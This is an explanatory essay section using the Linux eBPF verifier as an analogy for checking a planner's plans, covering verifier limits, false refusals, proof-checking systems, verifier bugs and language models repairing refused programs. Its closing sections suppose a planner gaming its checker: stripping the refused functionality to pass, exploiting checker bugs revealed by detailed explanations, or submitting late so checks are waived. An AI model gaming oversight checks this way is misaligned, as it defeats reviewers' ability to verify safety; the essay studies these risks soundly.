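The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already refuses programs that it can't check. eBPF lets people run their own programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A bad memory access there could crash the machine, so the kernel's verifier checks each program before it runs. Like a conformant plan, the program has to be safe whatever its inputs are.

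According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier starts at a program's first instruction, follows every possible path and simulates each instruction. Every branch can double the number of paths, so the check needs a limit. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, raised the limit to one million simulated instructions, which took a typical machine about a tenth of a second. According to eBPF Docs, the limit had been 128,000, and a program could contain about 4,000 instructions at most. Programs loaded by users without special privileges are still limited to 4,096 instructions.

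A program's length is a poor predictor of how much work it takes to verify. In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, viveksb007 (2026) compiles the same source code in two ways. The verifier rejects the 38-instruction version after reaching its limit of a million simulated instructions, but accepts the 43-instruction version after simulating 6,742. Most programs never reach the limit, though, because eBPF programs tend to be small (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023).

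The verifier also refuses some short, safe programs because it doesn't track how values depend on one another. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up $u$ bytes, where $u$ is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte $u$ and has at most $800 - u$ bytes, so it can't run past the end. But the verifier records only that the second record's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and refuses the program. K0 refuses the "$p$ or $q$" plan for much the same reason, since it also treats connected unknowns as separate.

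### How developers adapt

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 code changes that developers made in popular eBPF projects because the verifier had refused a safe program. In 27 of them, developers split a program into smaller ones or simplified it to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22, they rewrote the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. Other changes helped the verifier track values or worked around its bugs.

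BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, was designed as two eBPF programs. To stay within the kernel's limits, its developers had to split it into seven and restrict the size of the data it could handle. Passing information between the seven programs also slowed it down. The kernel has since raised its limits, but developers still regularly have to adjust complex programs to fit.

Most reported refusals are justified. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 refusals from forum questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 of them (81 per cent), the program had a real bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the cause lay in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. These figures don't give the error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely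 to ask about the ones that puzzle them, and the kernel's tests aren't typical programs.

### Asking the planner for a proof

A checker with limited computing resources can approve more plans if the planner does the hard reasoning. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed such a system for eBPF, called BCF. When the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it produces a formula that is unsatisfiable if the step is safe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the kernel only checks the proof. With BCF, the verifier could approve 403 of 512 safe programs it had previously refused. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked even the largest in about three seconds.

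In the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its main step adds the starting point $u$ to the length $800 - u$, so that the two unknowns cancel. The solver finds this step, and the kernel can check it without relying on the solver to be correct. Some valid plans may have no proof that fits the budget, and the kernel still refuses those.

But the proof checker must itself be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, including invalid rules of algebra and steps whose conclusions it accepted without checking. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program approved. A computer-checked proof shows that their replacement, Keel, accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and that its running time and memory use grow only linearly with the input. In their tests, Keel rejected the forgeries and accepted every genuine proof that BCF's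 checker had accepted. Keel's guarantee still depends on other software, including the part of the verifier that generates the formula.

### When a sound method has an unsound program

The verifier has had serious bugs too. In one, CVE-2022-23222, it wrongly allowed arithmetic on a certain kind of pointer that might be null (zero). An attacker's program could copy such a pointer and add one to the copy. If the original was null, the verifier treated the copy as zero too, although it was really one. The attacker could use this difference to read and write arbitrary memory.

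The code behind this bug listed the pointer types for which arithmetic was forbidden and allowed it for all others. When developers added a new type, they didn't add it to the list. If the code had listed the permitted types instead, the same oversight would have caused the verifier to refuse some safe programs. The rule of refusing whatever the checker can't settle should therefore apply to every part of the checker, not just its final verdict.

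Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, examined 642 eBPF vulnerabilities and traced 114 (18 per cent) to the verifier. They chose the sample to cover different types of weakness, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how common verifier bugs are. Still, these bugs show that a reviewer can't assume soundness just because the method is sound on paper.

The eBPF record also provides little evidence of how well refusal works against a determined adversary. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF in practice no longer aims to support programs from untrusted users, and its safety rules are meant to catch programming errors rather than attacks. Most of the programs it checks come from developers who want them to be safe.

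### The best plans may be the ones refused

A plan that makes full use of its resources often depends on exact relationships that a simple checker does not track. In the buffer example, the second record fits only because its length shrinks as the first one grows. By the verifier's arithmetic, the program would pass with a buffer of 1,600 bytes, so the developer could get approval by adding 800 bytes to the buffer. A delivery plan with an hour to spare between stages may also be easier to check than one in which every van arrives just in time.

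Where spare capacity is too expensive, a reviewer can sometimes replace part of the check with a safeguard that operates while the plan runs. Rex, a system built by Jia and colleagues, relies on the rules of the programming language Rust for much of its safety, rather than on the eBPF verifier. It uses a timer to stop programs that run too long instead of proving in advance that they will finish. Such safeguards suit plans that can be stopped partway without harm, but they are of little use if the dangerous step can't be undone.

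Refusal is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. When the kernel refuses a program, it keeps running without that program. But if a reviewer refuses every plan for evacuating a burning hospital, the patients are still in danger. An organisation can prepare by checking a simple plan in advance, so that a reviewer who refuses a better plan under time pressure can fall back on the simple one.

### Pressure to loosen the rule

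Competition and urgency can push a reviewer to approve more plans. Raising the checker's budget, as the kernel's developers did in 2019, keeps the guarantee, because the checker still approves only what it has proved. Approving plans that the checker left undecided is quicker and has no immediate downside, but it gives up the guarantee. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output did something similar when they approved twice as many changes without comment.

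Automatic refusal holds up better under pressure than human judgment, since nobody has to say no to a colleague. But a developer with enough privileges can avoid the eBPF verifier by writing a kernel module, an older kind of extension in which a simple mistake can crash the machine. A rule that refuses too many good plans may therefore make the whole system less safe by sending people to a route that has no check.

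### What an approval doesn't cover

A sound check covers only what the model includes. Chen and colleagues traced 420 of their 642 vulnerabilities, or 65 per cent, to the parts of the kernel that programs use once they are running. In one case, two processors could each wait forever for a lock that the other held. The verifier couldn't have detected this, because it doesn't model the order in which different parts of the kernel acquire locks.

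The verifier also accepts harmful programs that satisfy its memory-safety rules. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug that the verifier lets through. The worst real example was a program that reported filenames and leaked about four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory with each one. The verifier had confirmed that the copied data would fit in its destination, but it could not determine where the filename ended.

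An approved plan can also change before anyone carries it out. The kernel translates each approved program into processor instructions. On one type of processor, the translator added an instruction that overwrote a correct result, so the program that ran was not the one the verifier had checked. Similarly, an agent could interpret the steps of a detailed plan differently from the reviewer who approved it.

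Sampling isn't a sound check either, because a plan that succeeds in all of 38,000 random simulations may still fail in some rare case. The estimate of a plan's probability of success also has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one such error grows with repeated attempts. If each bad plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, a planner that submits a thousand of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The reviewer can reduce this to 0.1 per cent by running about 73,000 simulations per plan instead of 38,000, but has to know roughly how many attempts to expect.

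### When refusal teaches a planner

A planner can learn to write plans that pass if a refusal shows what was missing. The verifier's messages have often not shown this. Zheng and colleagues found that nine different kinds of mistake could produce the same error message, because the message gave the point where the check had stopped, not where the program had gone wrong.

They built a tool that finds where the verifier lost the fact it needed, and tested whether this helped language models repair 75 refused programs. At the first attempt, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 with the verifier's original log and 38 with the tool's explanation. A much smaller model went from none to eight. A second attempt also helped, bringing GLM 5.2 to around 50 repairs with either kind of message.

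The kernel's developers made a similar change in August 2026, when they merged a redesign by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi, recorded in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026). Many of the verifier's messages now include the reason for a refusal, the events that led to it and a suggested repair. Dwivedi wrote that unclear messages had become a more serious bottleneck now that AI agents write and revise programs so quickly.

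Zheng and colleagues counted a repair only if the program also still did its job. This condition matters because a program that does nothing is easy to prove safe. A planner rewarded only for passing a safety check might learn to leave out whatever caused the refusal, even if that was the point of the plan.

A planner may also learn things that apply to only one checker. Developers of Cilium, a networking project, wrapped a simple memory read in low-level assembly code because the verifier had trouble with the compiler's usual output. This made the program easier to verify but harder for a person to read. Such tricks may stop working when the checker changes, and LWN, a Linux news site, reports that verifier changes are among eBPF users' biggest frustrations.

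Explaining refusals in detail is risky if the checker has bugs, because the explanations may help a planner find a bug sooner. It is safe if the checker is sound, since any plan the checker accepts is then valid in the model.

Refusing plans that can't be checked does little to change how a planner writes them if they go ahead anyway. For example, if a reviewer waives the check whenever a deadline is close, a planner rewarded for every plan that gets carried out would do better by submitting its plans late than by making them easier to check.
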